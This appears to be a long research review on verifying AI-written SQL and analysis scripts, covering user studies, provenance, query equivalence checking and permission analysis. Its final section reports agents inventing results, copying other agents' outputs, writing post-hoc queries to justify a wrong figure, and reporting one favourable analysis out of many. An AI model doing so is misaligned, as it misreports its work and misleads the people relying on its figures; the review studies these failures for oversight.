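Ipeirotis and Zheng tested how people who know SQL work with AI-written queries. They hired 20 analysts and graduate students through a freelancing site. Ten used a commercial system in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote queries that they could read, edit and run. The other ten wrote their own queries for the same databases. Both groups answered the same 12 questions, with hints about which columns to use.

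The group with AI-written queries took 31% less time per question. They answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for the people who wrote their own SQL. Chance could explain this gap (p = 0.08), and part of it came from one session in which the AI system kept timing out. Without that session, the gap is 14 percentage points. Since the AI group worked faster, both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour (4.6 with the AI and 4.2 without).

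Most of the wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result: 34 of 65 in the AI group and 26 of 43 in the other group. One question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people in the AI group submitted a query with a visible mistake, the pattern `'%Adam%'`, which finds "Adam" anywhere in a name. The query also counted Douglas Adams and other authors with that surname, so it returned 39 instead of 21.

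Participants' positive remarks were a poor guide to whether they were right. The researchers analysed what was said by the eleven participants who talked clearly enough while they worked. People in the AI group said something positive, such as that the query looked correct, during 23 tasks and got 10 of those tasks wrong. Confusion was more informative, as the AI group solved 31% of the tasks on which they sounded confused and 67% of the others. An organisation should therefore be wary of treating "looks good to me" as evidence that someone has checked a query properly.

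The experiment doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes people caught, because the system did not save the model's first version of each query. A correct answer could mean that the model's first query was right or that the user fixed a wrong one. Ipeirotis and Zheng suggest measuring this by planting wrong queries, showing the SQL to only some participants, and counting how many of the wrong queries each group catches. Participants also received a fixed fee, so they lost no money by accepting a doubtful query.

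### Do explanations help?

An interface can explain a query instead of just displaying it. Two experiments on such explanations seem to disagree. One, already mentioned, is reported in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning et al., 2024). Its 26 participants worked only on queries that AI models had got wrong, and they did no better with a graph, a step-by-step view (DIY) or a chatbot (MISP) than when they edited the SQL directly.

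The experiment described in *SQLucid* (2024) found a large benefit. Like the earlier system with editable explanations, SQLucid lists a query's steps in English and lets the user correct them. It also highlights the columns that a step refers to and can show the rows that remain after it. Thirty students each used SQLucid, DIY and MISP for ten minutes. This table compares the two experiments:

| | Ning and colleagues | *SQLucid* |
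|---|---|---|
| Participants who did not know SQL | 9 of 26 | 15 of 30 |
| AI's first query was right | never | about half the time |
| Correct when editing SQL directly | 55% | not tested |
| Correct with the graph | 60% | not tested |
| Correct with DIY | 56% | 67% |
| Correct with MISP | 53% | 56% |
| Correct with SQLucid | not tested | 85% |

The results are compatible, since neither experiment compared SQLucid with editing SQL directly. SQLucid did much better than DIY and MISP, but those tools had done no better than direct editing. So we don't know how much of SQLucid's advantage would remain in a comparison with direct editing.

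The percentages also can't be compared directly, because someone who accepted every first query would have scored zero in the experiment by Ning and colleagues and about 50% in the second experiment. MISP's 56% in the second experiment is therefore only slightly better than accepting every query. That experiment's scores also leave out tasks that people skipped or never reached, which probably made all three tools look better. With MISP, people completed an average of only three of their eight tasks.

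Part of SQLucid's advantage may come from making repairs easier. DIY lets people swap one column or value for another through a menu, but not add a missing condition. With SQLucid, people can add or delete steps. In the experiment by Ning and colleagues, most of the people who tried DIY thought it helped them find errors, but half thought it was no use for fixing them. For a reviewer who only needs to accept or reject an agent's work, finding errors matters more than fixing them, so SQLucid might help less than the 85% suggests.

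In a smaller test with eight people, participants got 81.6% of answers right with only SQLucid's written steps and 84.3% with the full system, which adds highlighted columns and intermediate rows. These additions improved accuracy only slightly, but people felt significantly more confident with them.

In the experiment by Ning and colleagues, novices used the step-by-step explanation for 86% of the queries that offered it, and experts for 53%. One expert found it redundant because most errors were obvious at first glance. People were better at fixing mistakes confined to one place, such as a wrong value in a filter (61%), than mistakes in joins (48%). The faulty query for net sales has the harder kind of mistake.

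### Mistakes that depend on the data

One of SQLucid's developers used it to solve 100 tasks and got 89 right. In one failure, the query searched for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database uses "France". The condition looks correct in SQL and in a plain English explanation, so only someone who checks the data can find the mistake.

Such mistakes are common. *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) analysed failed queries from six language models and attributed 41.3% of the failures to misunderstandings of the database, such as searching for "California" in a column that contains "CA". A language model categorised the failures, and it was right in 88% of the cases that the researchers checked by hand.

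A reader can find other mistakes from the query alone. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined 4,602 wrong queries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and found that 26% of the errors were apparent without knowing the question. Some of these errors prevent a query from running, but SQLite, a widely used database system, runs others without warning. For example, if a query divides one whole number by another, SQLite drops the fraction, so a ratio of 1.416 becomes 1. If a query uses `=` to compare a value with a list of results, SQLite compares it only with the first.

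Shen and colleagues built a program that checks for known patterns like these before a person sees the query. A reviewer could then focus on whether the query answers the question and makes the right assumptions about the data.

### Experts also approve wrong queries

More expertise would help, but experts miss mistakes too. BIRD, the benchmark from which Ipeirotis and Zheng took their questions, pairs each question with a human-written reference query. Annotators worked double-blind, and experts then reviewed the results. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) still found errors in 52.8% of a widely used subset of about 500 examples.

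That figure also counts ambiguous questions and incorrect background information, so the share of wrong queries is smaller. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) reports that a fully corrected version of the subset changes 26.5% of the reference queries. Zhu, Choi and their colleagues corrected 52% of the queries in a separate sample of 2,500 examples from BIRD's training data.

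Some of these mistakes were easy to see. One question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query uses a column called `Enrollment (K-12)`, which also counts kindergarteners. Noticing others required technical knowledge. For example, a query from another benchmark put the latitude before the longitude in a function that expects the longitude first.

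Even a dedicated audit can miss many errors. SQL experts had already checked the BIRD subset and found errors in 32.3% of its examples, but Jin and Zhu found more with the help of an AI agent. For each example, the agent ran up to 30 test queries against the database and then wrote a report. Human experts still had to make the final decisions because the agent was wrong about 17% of the examples it flagged.

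These figures don't measure how often a reviewer would miss an agent's mistake. BIRD's annotators worked through many questions about unfamiliar databases, whereas an analyst reviewing a query about their own company knows the data much better. Some of the corrections may also involve details, such as how a query handles ties, that wouldn't change the answer on the current data.

But such mistakes can matter later. When Zhu and Choi judged queries only by their results, the false positive rate averaged 32.8%, because a wrong query can return the right result on a particular database. The faulty join gives the correct net sales in any month when no order has more than one refund, so an agent's query with that join could pass a check in March and produce a wrong figure in April.

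### Checking a script instead

People who check AI-written scripts have many of the same problems. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 analysts at a software company check analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. Most of the analyses contained an error. The analysts could see the Python code, an English explanation, and tables of the original and intermediate data. In 41 of 52 checks, they started with the procedure to find out what the AI had done. After they noticed a possible problem, they often turned to the data to investigate.

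Analysts used the data and their general knowledge to catch mistakes that were hard to see in the code. One analyst noticed from the product table that the AI's list of top-rated Nivea products left out those under the brand "Nivea Men". Another questioned a ranking of Bollywood films because it included *Jurassic World*. But the AI's explanation could mislead people. One analyst used the explanation and code to work out what result to expect, then approved a wrong answer because it matched.

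Some analysts who were less comfortable with Python compared the Python steps with the SQL they would have written. One called this "translating Python into the technologies I know". They might have found a query easier to check, but mainly because they were used to SQL. An analyst who works in Python every day might prefer a script for the same reason.

Gu and colleagues studied how people check, while a later experiment suggests how often checking fails. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) recruited 18 people who regularly analyse data in Python. They chose six tasks that the AI always failed, with two known problems in each, and told participants they were responsible for finding its mistakes. In 31 of 108 attempts, participants said they had finished while a problem remained.

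Participants used three interfaces. One was an ordinary chat. Another split the task into steps, each with code and a list of assumptions that people could edit. The third split the whole task into editable assumptions, a plan and code. People stopped too early 13 times with the chat, 8 times with the steps and 10 times with the three-part version, differences that chance could easily explain (p = 0.61). But they found the AI's work significantly easier to verify with the two new interfaces than with the chat. Similarly, people who used WaitGPT's diagrams were more confident but didn't catch many more mistakes.

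Outside experiments, people may not read the code at all. For *Vibe Analysis*, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use language models to create data visualisations. When describing how they check results, eight mentioned looking for visible errors, five spot checks, four running the code, and only two looking through it. Spivak and colleagues caution that such counts don't show how common a practice is in the profession, and people may do checks they don't mention in a half-hour interview. But someone who only looks for visible errors would probably miss a faulty join that made a large total slightly too high.

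None of these studies compares declarative and imperative versions of the same AI work. Researchers could do so by showing some people the faulty join in SQL and others the same join in Pandas, with correct versions mixed in to measure false alarms. The existing results can't replace that test, because the studies used different mistakes and participants, and some counted the mistakes people caught while others counted the ones they repaired.

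### When is a query worth reading?

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), it is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In the paper's experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when a task was hard to do without them. Overreliance increased when the explanations were harder to understand and decreased when people could earn a bonus for doing the task properly.

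A reviewer can think about a query in the same way. Let *p* be the chance that the query is wrong, *d* the chance that reading it would reveal the mistake, and *L* the loss if nobody notices. Reading is worth its cost *c* only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The model that Zhu and Choi trained correctly answers about 93% of the questions in corrected versions of the BIRD subset, which is similar to the score for human experts. Suppose that *p* is 7%, that reading the query reveals half of all mistakes, and that a mistake costs $1,000. The expected benefit of reading is then $35. Reading costs $20 if it takes an analyst 15 minutes at $80 an hour, so it is worthwhile. If a better model reduces *p* to 2%, the benefit falls to $10, and a sensible analyst would stop reading such queries. The analyst may stop much earlier if someone else bears the loss.

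Making an artifact clearer can make it easier to read or make its mistakes easier to notice, but it doesn't always do both. A plan in English, for example, is very easy to read. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an AI agent wrote a list of steps for everyday tasks such as planning a trip or making a currency transaction. People could edit the plan before the agent acted on it and take part while it carried out the steps. The researchers judged performance by both the quality of the plan and the accuracy of the actions.

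Both matter because a plausible plan can leave out the detail that makes the work wrong. For net sales, the agent might propose the following:

1. Match the refunds to the orders.
2. Subtract the refunds from the order amounts.
3. Total the results by region.

This plan describes both the correct query and the faulty one, so approving it doesn't prevent the mistake. A note that the join turned three orders into four rows would be just as quick to read and would give the reviewer a reason to look at the query.

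## What can an auditor do with a query that a script does not allow?

A reviewer who expects to gain little from reading a query will reasonably skip it, but an auditor can still rerun it later and programs can analyse it. An auditor might want to rerun an agent's work, trace a figure to its inputs, compare two versions, prove that the work has some property, or limit what the code could have read or changed. SQL is better than scripts mainly for tracing, comparing and proving, and only when the queries are fairly simple.

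| | Bare answer | Script | Formula | SQL query | Dataflow graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | no | with the same data and software | with the same workbook | with the same data | if the graph is the program |
| Trace a figure | no | if something records the run | to cells | to rows | to tables and steps |
| Compare versions on all possible data | no | rarely | if simple | if simple | if its nodes are simple |
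| Prove a property | no | rarely | if simple | if simple | if its nodes are simple |
| Limit what it can touch | no | with a sandbox | mostly by design | with a read-only account | depends on its nodes |

### Rerunning the work

An auditor with only a bare answer could ask the agent again, but the agent might use a different method. With any of the other forms, the auditor can repeat the original calculation, provided someone kept the data. Suppose a customer returns part of order 1 after the agent's report, and the company refunds 20. The query for net sales now gives 200 for North. Without a dated copy of the tables, the auditor can't tell whether the agent's 220 was wrong or the data changed.

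Some results change even when the data don't. Spreadsheet programs constantly recalculate "volatile" functions such as `TODAY` and `RAND`, and a query that uses `CURRENT_DATE` to find the last 30 days of refunds covers a different period each day. A query limited to ten rows without a specified order may return a different ten next time. Chlipala generally welcomes the freedom SQL gives an engine, but accepts in *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* that reproducing a data analysis requires a specification with only one possible answer.

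Scripts have the same problems and also depend on particular versions of Python and its libraries. A container, which packages a script with its software, largely solves the version problem, so the need to rerun work is not a strong reason to prefer SQL.

### Tracing the 220 to its rows

Lineage is the record of which input rows and operations produced a given output value. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, compare several precise definitions. The oldest collects all the input rows that contributed to an output row. A system can work this out by labelling every input row and passing the labels along. If the three orders are o1 to o3 and the refunds of 50 and 30 are r1 and r2, the query for net sales produces these labels:

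| Step | Row | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Total refunds per order | order 2: 80 | r1, r2 |
| Attach totals to orders | order 1: 100, no refund | o1 |
| | order 2: 200, refund 80 | o2, r1, r2 |
| | order 3: 300, no refund | o3 |
| Total per region | North: 220 | o1, o2, r1, r2 |
| | South: 300 | o3 |

An auditor who doubts the 220 now has only four rows to check, which helps much more when the tables contain a million rows. This doesn't require a special database. *Language-integrated provenance in Haskell* (2018) describes rewriting a query so that it carries its own labels, then running it as ordinary SQL.

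Why-provenance is more detailed than lineage because it separates the combinations of rows that could each produce a result on their own. In an example from Cheney and colleagues, a query lists travel agencies that offer boat tours. BayTours is listed because it has boat tours in Santa Cruz and Monterey. Lineage puts both tours in one set, while why-provenance shows that either one is enough. An auditor who discovers that the Monterey tour doesn't exist therefore knows that BayTours still belongs on the list.

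Where-provenance identifies the cells the query copied a value from. The word "North" in the result comes from the region column of orders 1 and 2. The 220 has no where-provenance, because the query calculated it rather than copying it from a cell. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) therefore proposes tracking how results depend on the input through calculations as well as copies.

Lineage helps an auditor find bad rows that went into a figure, but not rows that were wrongly left out. If a clerk had typed "South" for order 3 by mistake, North's correct total would be 520, but the lineage of the 220 total wouldn't include order 3.

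It can also miss double counting. The faulty join that gives 420 for North uses the same four rows as the correct query, but it counts order 2 twice, once with each refund. How-provenance, another type that Cheney and colleagues describe, records how rows combine and how often a query uses each one.

The auditor needs the exact query that ran, because two queries that always give the same answer can have different provenance. The boat-tour query could take each agency's name from the table of agencies or from the table of tours. The results would be identical, but someone tracing a misspelt name would reach a different cell depending on which query ran.

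Formulas give a coarser trace. Excel can draw arrows to the cells that a formula reads, but H2 reads the whole range `$D$2:$D$4`, so the arrows for North's total also include order 3. A script leaves no such trace unless something records its run. But programmers can step through a script with an ordinary debugger, whereas a database may execute a query by a plan that doesn't resemble it. *I-Rex* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a debugger that lets people step through an SQL query's logic instead of the plan.

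### Comparing two versions

If an agent rewrites last month's query to make it faster, the auditor wants to know whether the new version still means the same thing. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) cites an industrial study in which language models proposed over 3,100 rewrites of working queries, and about a third of the rewrites returned different results from the original.

An auditor can check a rewritten query by running it and the original on real data. *ReSequel* (Fathollahzadeh, Mansour and Boehm, 2026) verifies AI-written rewrites on samples of the data. But if the sample contains no order with two refunds, the faulty join passes. A stronger test is whether the two queries are equivalent, meaning that they give the same result on every possible database.

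No one can run a query on every possible database, but in 1977 Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin showed that this isn't always necessary. For queries that only select rows, join tables and pick columns, and that ignore duplicates, a program can always decide whether two are equivalent. Take these two queries, which both list the regions with refunded orders:

```sql
-- Query A
SELECT DISTINCT o.region
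FROM orders AS o
JOIN refunds AS r ON r.order_id = o.order_id;

-- Query B
SELECT DISTINCT o.region
FROM orders AS o
JOIN refunds AS r ON r.order_id = o.order_id
JOIN refunds AS s ON s.order_id = o.order_id;
```

The program first builds a tiny database that contains only what query A needs to return something: one order from a region X and one refund on that order. It then runs query B on this database. B can match the same refund twice, so it also returns X. Whenever A returns a region, the database must contain rows that follow this pattern, so B will return that region too. The program then builds a tiny database for B, with one order from X and two refunds on it, and runs A, which also returns X. The two queries therefore agree on every database.

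The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. But the difficulty grows with the size of the queries, not the data, and many queries join only a few tables.

### Duplicate rows and harder queries

SQL keeps duplicate rows unless the query includes `DISTINCT`. Without it, query A returns North twice in the sales example, once for each refund on order 2. Query B returns North four times, because it pairs each of the two refunds with itself and with the other. The proof above no longer applies, and the two queries are not equivalent.

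An auditor might test for containment after an agent claims that it only tightened a filter. One query is contained in another if it never returns anything that the other doesn't, counting repeats if SQL keeps them. *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (Badia, Noguera and colleagues, 2026) summarises what programs can decide in each case.

| Question about select-join queries | Ignoring duplicates | Keeping duplicates |
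|---|---|---|
| Are two queries equivalent? | decidable | decidable |
| Does one contain the other? | decidable | open |
| Does one contain the other, if both may use unions? | decidable | undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no program can answer the question correctly in every case. *Attacking Diophantus* (Konstantinidis, Li and Mogavero, 2026) reports that researchers have been unable to settle the open question for more than thirty years, and solves it for a larger class of queries than before.

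Many real queries remove duplicates in one part and keep them in another. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* shows that if two such select-join queries ever return different results, they do so on some database with at most 2^*w* × |*Q*| rows. Here |*Q*| is the number of times the query refers to a table, and *w* is the number of columns in which different values produce extra copies of a result. With three table references and two such columns, the limit is 12 rows. A program can therefore prove the queries equivalent by ruling out any difference on databases up to that size.

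Martens (2026) argues in *Time to Move on* that query languages should abandon duplicates and empty values, and reports that a language called Rel already does so successfully. This change would bring practice closer to the simpler theory. Empty values also caused the earlier error in which a filter dropped the orders without refunds.

None of these results covers the query for net sales, because it subtracts, adds up and keeps unmatched orders. Equivalence is undecidable for SQL in general, and scripts are harder still. If two ordinary database queries are not equivalent, a program that tries one small database after another will eventually find one on which they return different results. The same search can get stuck on a pair of scripts, because one of them may run forever, and no general method can tell whether it will.

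### What checkers can do anyway

Because query equivalence is undecidable, no tool can settle every case, but tools can still be useful. Some look for a proof that two queries are equivalent, and others look for a counterexample, a database on which the queries give different results. For the correct and faulty net sales queries, a database with one order of 200 and refunds of 50 and 30 is a counterexample. The correct query gives 120 and the faulty one gives 320, so an auditor who knows no SQL can see which is wrong.

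Counterexample searches have become much better. *Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that handled all 997 pairs of queries in its test, including 271 that weren't equivalent. The best earlier tool of this kind handled only 716. But a search that finds no counterexample has only ruled one out for tables up to a certain size. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* reports that in one set of tests for *VeriEQL*, about a fifth of the pairs the tool listed as "checked" were not equivalent. Two of those pairs needed counterexamples with over a thousand rows.

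*SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) applies the idea to agents. An agent translates the same question into SQL twice, for example once for speed and once for readability. The system then tries to prove that the two queries are equivalent in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If they are not equivalent, at least one is wrong. SeQLean settled 112 of 397 pairs in one collection and 42 of 64 in another. Its search also reported 15 counterexamples in the first collection, but the researchers discarded them all as artifacts of how the system models SQL.

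Gadgil and colleagues argue that two wrong translations are unlikely to be wrong in exactly the same way. Their argument is less convincing when both translations come from the same model. If the manager wanted to deduct only refunds already paid out, and the request didn't say so, both queries could easily leave out that condition and still match. The two collections consist of hand-written pairs for testing rewrite rules, so the results don't show how often this happens.

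SeQLean also treats tables as sets. If order 2 had two refunds of 50 and the table had no refund numbers, the two rows would be identical and a set would contain only one. A SeQLean proof doesn't cover such a table. SeQLean's creators consider this reasonable because most stored tables have a column that makes each row unique.

People can state facts about the data, and the system reports which of those facts a proof needs. For instance, a proof that the faulty join matches the correct query would depend on no order having more than one refund. An auditor can check that assumption against the refunds table in seconds, and can discuss it with a manager more easily than the join itself.

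### Permission rules

Proof works best in languages that leave out features that are hard to reason about. Many applications keep their access rules in ordinary code, so an auditor has to read that code to find out who can do what. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) presents a separate language for these rules, which Amazon uses in its products. Cedar has no general loops, and its rules can't change any data. Because of these limits, a program can translate the rules exactly into logical formulas, and a solver can always decide whether two versions of the rules allow the same requests.

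In one example, one rule lets everyone create to-do lists and see which lists they own, and a second rule forbids interns from creating lists. When someone combines the two rules into one, the analysis finds a request that only the old version allows, in which an intern named Aaron asks to see his own lists. The new rule accidentally blocks interns from both actions, and adding one condition fixes it. In tests, questions like this took an average of 75 milliseconds to encode and solve.

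An agent that changes permissions could attach such a comparison to its work. Similarly, a reviewer could use a solver to confirm that, under the refund policy described earlier, the agent can never pay a request from North for more than 100 without sending it to a manager.

Amazon also analyses the older policy language that its cloud customers use. Its tool, Zelkova, translates policies into formulas and checks properties such as whether outsiders have access (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*). Customers can list critical permissions that developers must never grant and block any policy that grants them, as Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* explains. One of the solvers behind Amazon's policy analysis now handles about a billion calls a day across several uses, according to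 *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*.

Someone still has to decide which property to check. Amazon found that it couldn't expect most customers to write one, so it built a service that lists who outside the organisation can reach each resource and lets the customer confirm whether that access is intentional. People may find it easier to judge a list of what the rules allow than the rules themselves.

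Chlipala counts Zelkova as an early success, but considers its task fundamentally simpler than verifying software in general. A permission rule allows or denies a single request, while a sales query has to combine any number of rows.

### Where the guarantees lapse

An agent can write valid SQL that loses most of these advantages. For example, it can write a recursive query, which feeds its results back into itself, to list everyone below a manager. No algorithm can always determine whether two recursive queries would return the same results on every database, even when the queries are simple.

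A query can also call a function written in a general-purpose language, which an auditor then has to inspect like any script. The function may even be a language model. *iPDB* (Kumarasinghe, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends SQL so that a query can match processors with motherboards by asking a model whether each pair is compatible. The auditor can read the question and see which pairs the model accepted, but can't work out from the query why the model accepted them or prove that it will accept them again.

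If an agent uses such filters, the auditor needs to see the intermediate results. *Carnot* (Russo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks for the main complaints about a product. A model's filter for "complaints" could silently exclude important sources. The paper's system shows each step in a notebook, where the analyst can look at the data before and after the filter.

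A more ordinary problem is that queries can be long. *A vision of AI for data work*, an essay by a data scientist, describes a product manager who wanted to break down the results of an experiment in a way the company's platform didn't support. Claude wrote a query several hundred lines long. The result looked plausible, but on a quick reading the query seemed wrong.

### Semantic layers keep queries short

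The essay recommends a semantic layer, which is a shared set of definitions for measures such as net sales or daily active users. Analysts write each definition once, and everyone's queries refer to it. The sales example could have this definition:

```
net_sales = total of (order amount - all refunds on that order)
```

The agent would then only have to request `net_sales` by `region`, and the software would generate the SQL. A reviewer can check the request at a glance. An auditor can examine the definition once instead of checking every query for a slightly different version, and can use version control to see which definition applied on a given date.

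However, a mistake in the definition affects every report that uses it. The name can also mislead, since `net_sales` doesn't show whether it deducts unpaid refunds. And a semantic layer can only be used to answer questions that the people who built it anticipated. The product manager turned to Claude because the platform lacked the breakdown she needed. The essay proposes having AI help engineers add it to the platform, which would take longer but leave something that others can reuse.

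The essay's argument is plausible, but it gives no measurements. It describes a Python script of 50 to 100 lines as much easier to check than a transcript of Claude's reasoning, and it doesn't favour SQL over scripts as such. A short script may well be easier to audit than a 300-line query.

### What scripts can recover

Programmers have good tools for making scripts auditable. Version control shows who changed each line and when. Logs can record how many rows each step read and dropped, and some notebook tools record which code produced each value. Tests check that a script gives the right result in selected cases, such as an order with two refunds.

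Tests only cover the cases that someone thought of or that a program happened to generate. Gadgil and colleagues point out that random tests can easily miss the difference between "less than" and "at most". If a rule applies to refunds below 100 and the agent included refunds of exactly 100, only a test with that amount would reveal the error, whereas a proof covers every amount.

Limiting what code can do is the advantage of SQL that scripts can come closest to matching. A database administrator can give an agent an account that can read the orders and refunds tables and do nothing else. An auditor then knows that no query run from that account changed a refund. An ordinary Python script can delete files or send data over the internet, but an organisation can run it in a sandbox that prevents this.

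GitHub Next's *Agent Functions* proposes making that routine. Agents would build their work from small functions, each with defined inputs and outputs, tests and a list of the permissions it needs. A small virtual machine would run each function and enforce those permissions. In one example, an agent uses five functions to answer a problem that a user has reported, and only the last, which posts the reply, has write permission. This is a proposal, but the individual techniques are well established.

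An organisation that does all this can audit its scripts, but it has to set up and maintain the tools. A SQL database has built-in access control, and a program can often add lineage afterwards from the query and a copy of the data.

### What record-keeping rules ask for

Some long-standing rules apply to an agent's calculations even though they were not written for AI. Since 1977, US securities law has required public companies to keep books and records that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. The US standard on audit documentation, AS 1215, requires enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions, and to see who did the work and who reviewed it. An audit firm that used an agent and kept only "North 220" would struggle to meet that standard.

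The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An ordinary sales analysis isn't in that category, and a log of events doesn't necessarily contain the calculation behind a figure.

None of these rules requires SQL or any other declarative form. A saved script with its data, software versions and a record of who reviewed it could satisfy them as well as a query could.

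## Does the artifact show what the agent actually did?

A saved query is a record of the agent's work only if that query produced the figure. Suppose an agent reports net sales of 220 for North and attaches a SQL query. It may have run that query and reported the result. It may instead have reached 220 another way and written the query afterwards as an explanation. Or it may have run ten queries, each with a different definition of net sales, and attached the one with the most welcome result.

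If the agent ran the query and reported the result, the query is a faithful account of the calculation, even if it answers the wrong question. If the agent wrote the query afterwards, it may have nothing to do with how the agent got the figure. Even a faithful query leaves out the search that led to it, so someone reading the tenth query can't tell that the agent tried nine others first. The same is true of Python scripts, so faithfulness is a reason to ask for an artifact that runs, but not a reason to prefer SQL.

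### Explanations that no engine runs

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. No engine executes these steps, so the answer doesn't have to follow from them.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested how often this reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. Young gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and planted hints, such as an answer that the user seemed to favour. When hints changed their answers, the models acknowledged the hints in their reasoning at rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers that followed it. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of scoring the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

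A correct answer can also come with invalid reasoning. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues trained small models on artificial word problems where a program can check every step of the reasoning. For example, a step fails if it uses the number of manatees in a marsh where it needs the number of salivary glands in a manatee, even if both numbers are 21. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, the main model answered 58% correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of the invalid reasoning had no errors in form or arithmetic, so a reader would have had to compare each step with the problem to find the error.

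These models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones may do better. The experiment also measured whether the reasoning was valid, not whether it matched what happened inside the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, but also that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

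If a query names the wrong column, the database uses that column to calculate the answer, so a reader who finds the mistake has found part of the real calculation.

An agent's explanation of its code needs checking too. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that explained a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, typically as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it. A reviewer who ran the function a few dozen times would probably see a 10 or an 11.

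### Letting a program produce the answer

Researchers were already working around unreliable reasoning in 2023. Program-aided language models write code for a calculation and let a computer run it (Eida, Anand and colleagues, *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, 2026). Faithful Chain-of-Thought (Lyu and colleagues) translates a question into a program in Python or Datalog, a logic language for querying data, then solves the program. Young describes the resulting answers as faithful by construction, but points out that the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that can't be translated into symbols.

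An agent that runs SQL and reports the result has the same advantage, but as with the solver in *SatLM*, the query can still be wrong.

Agents don't always calculate the figures they report. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), some agents wrote confident reports with invented results, and others recalled published findings from their training data instead of analysing the data they had. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) isolated its agents from one another because some had found and copied other agents' outputs in trial runs.

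Code that an agent writes afterwards can still show whether a claim is true. Eida and colleagues asked four models to make statements about small tables, such as "Most people over 70 are self-employed or retired", and then to write a Python function to test each one. Only 48.7% of the statements by the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were true, although all of them referred to things in the table. More than 90% of the statements by the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, were true, and its tests agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. The functions don't reveal where a statement came from, but a reader may only want to know whether it is true.

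The researchers gave the models only the column names to write the tests from, so the models couldn't fit a test to the values, but an agent that has seen the data could. For example, it might overlook the refund of 30 and tell the manager that North's net sales are 250. If the manager then asks for the query, the agent could write one that deducts only the largest refund on each order, with `MAX(amount)` in place of `SUM(amount)`. That query would run and return 250. To catch the error, the manager would have to notice the `MAX` and ask why it is there.

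### One result out of a hundred

An agent can also run every query honestly and still mislead by reporting only one. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if data with no real effect would produce a result at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If someone runs 20 independent tests where there is no effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Analyses of the same data aren't independent, so the real chance is lower, but it still rises with each additional analysis.

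Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data and questions but opposing beliefs. The four questions included whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. The researchers assigned 20 agents to each belief on each question, 160 in total. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and didn't ask for any particular result. Each agent tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report.

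In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between their results widened as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. On immigration, it reached 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even in data shuffled so that immigration had no connection with people's attitudes.

Reviewers passed most of the chosen analyses after seeing about as much detail as a typical publication contains. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they checked. Each agent took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so almost anyone could afford to search this way.

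Reviewers can't see the problem partly because a single reasonable choice can decide the result. Gao and Xiao had 150 agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large US stock fund. The middle half of the agents' estimates of how fast trading volume changed spanned 10.69 percentage points a year. Whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was at most 0.25 points. The choice would be easy to see in a query, because one version adds up shares and the other adds up shares multiplied by price. But both look sensible, and a reader couldn't tell from either one how much the answer depends on the choice. The spread hardly changed after other AI agents reviewed the reports and the original agents revised them.

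People can also select results without meaning to, for example by rerunning an agent because the first answer looked odd and stopping when one looks right. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that models' analyses differ between runs even with the same prompt and settings.

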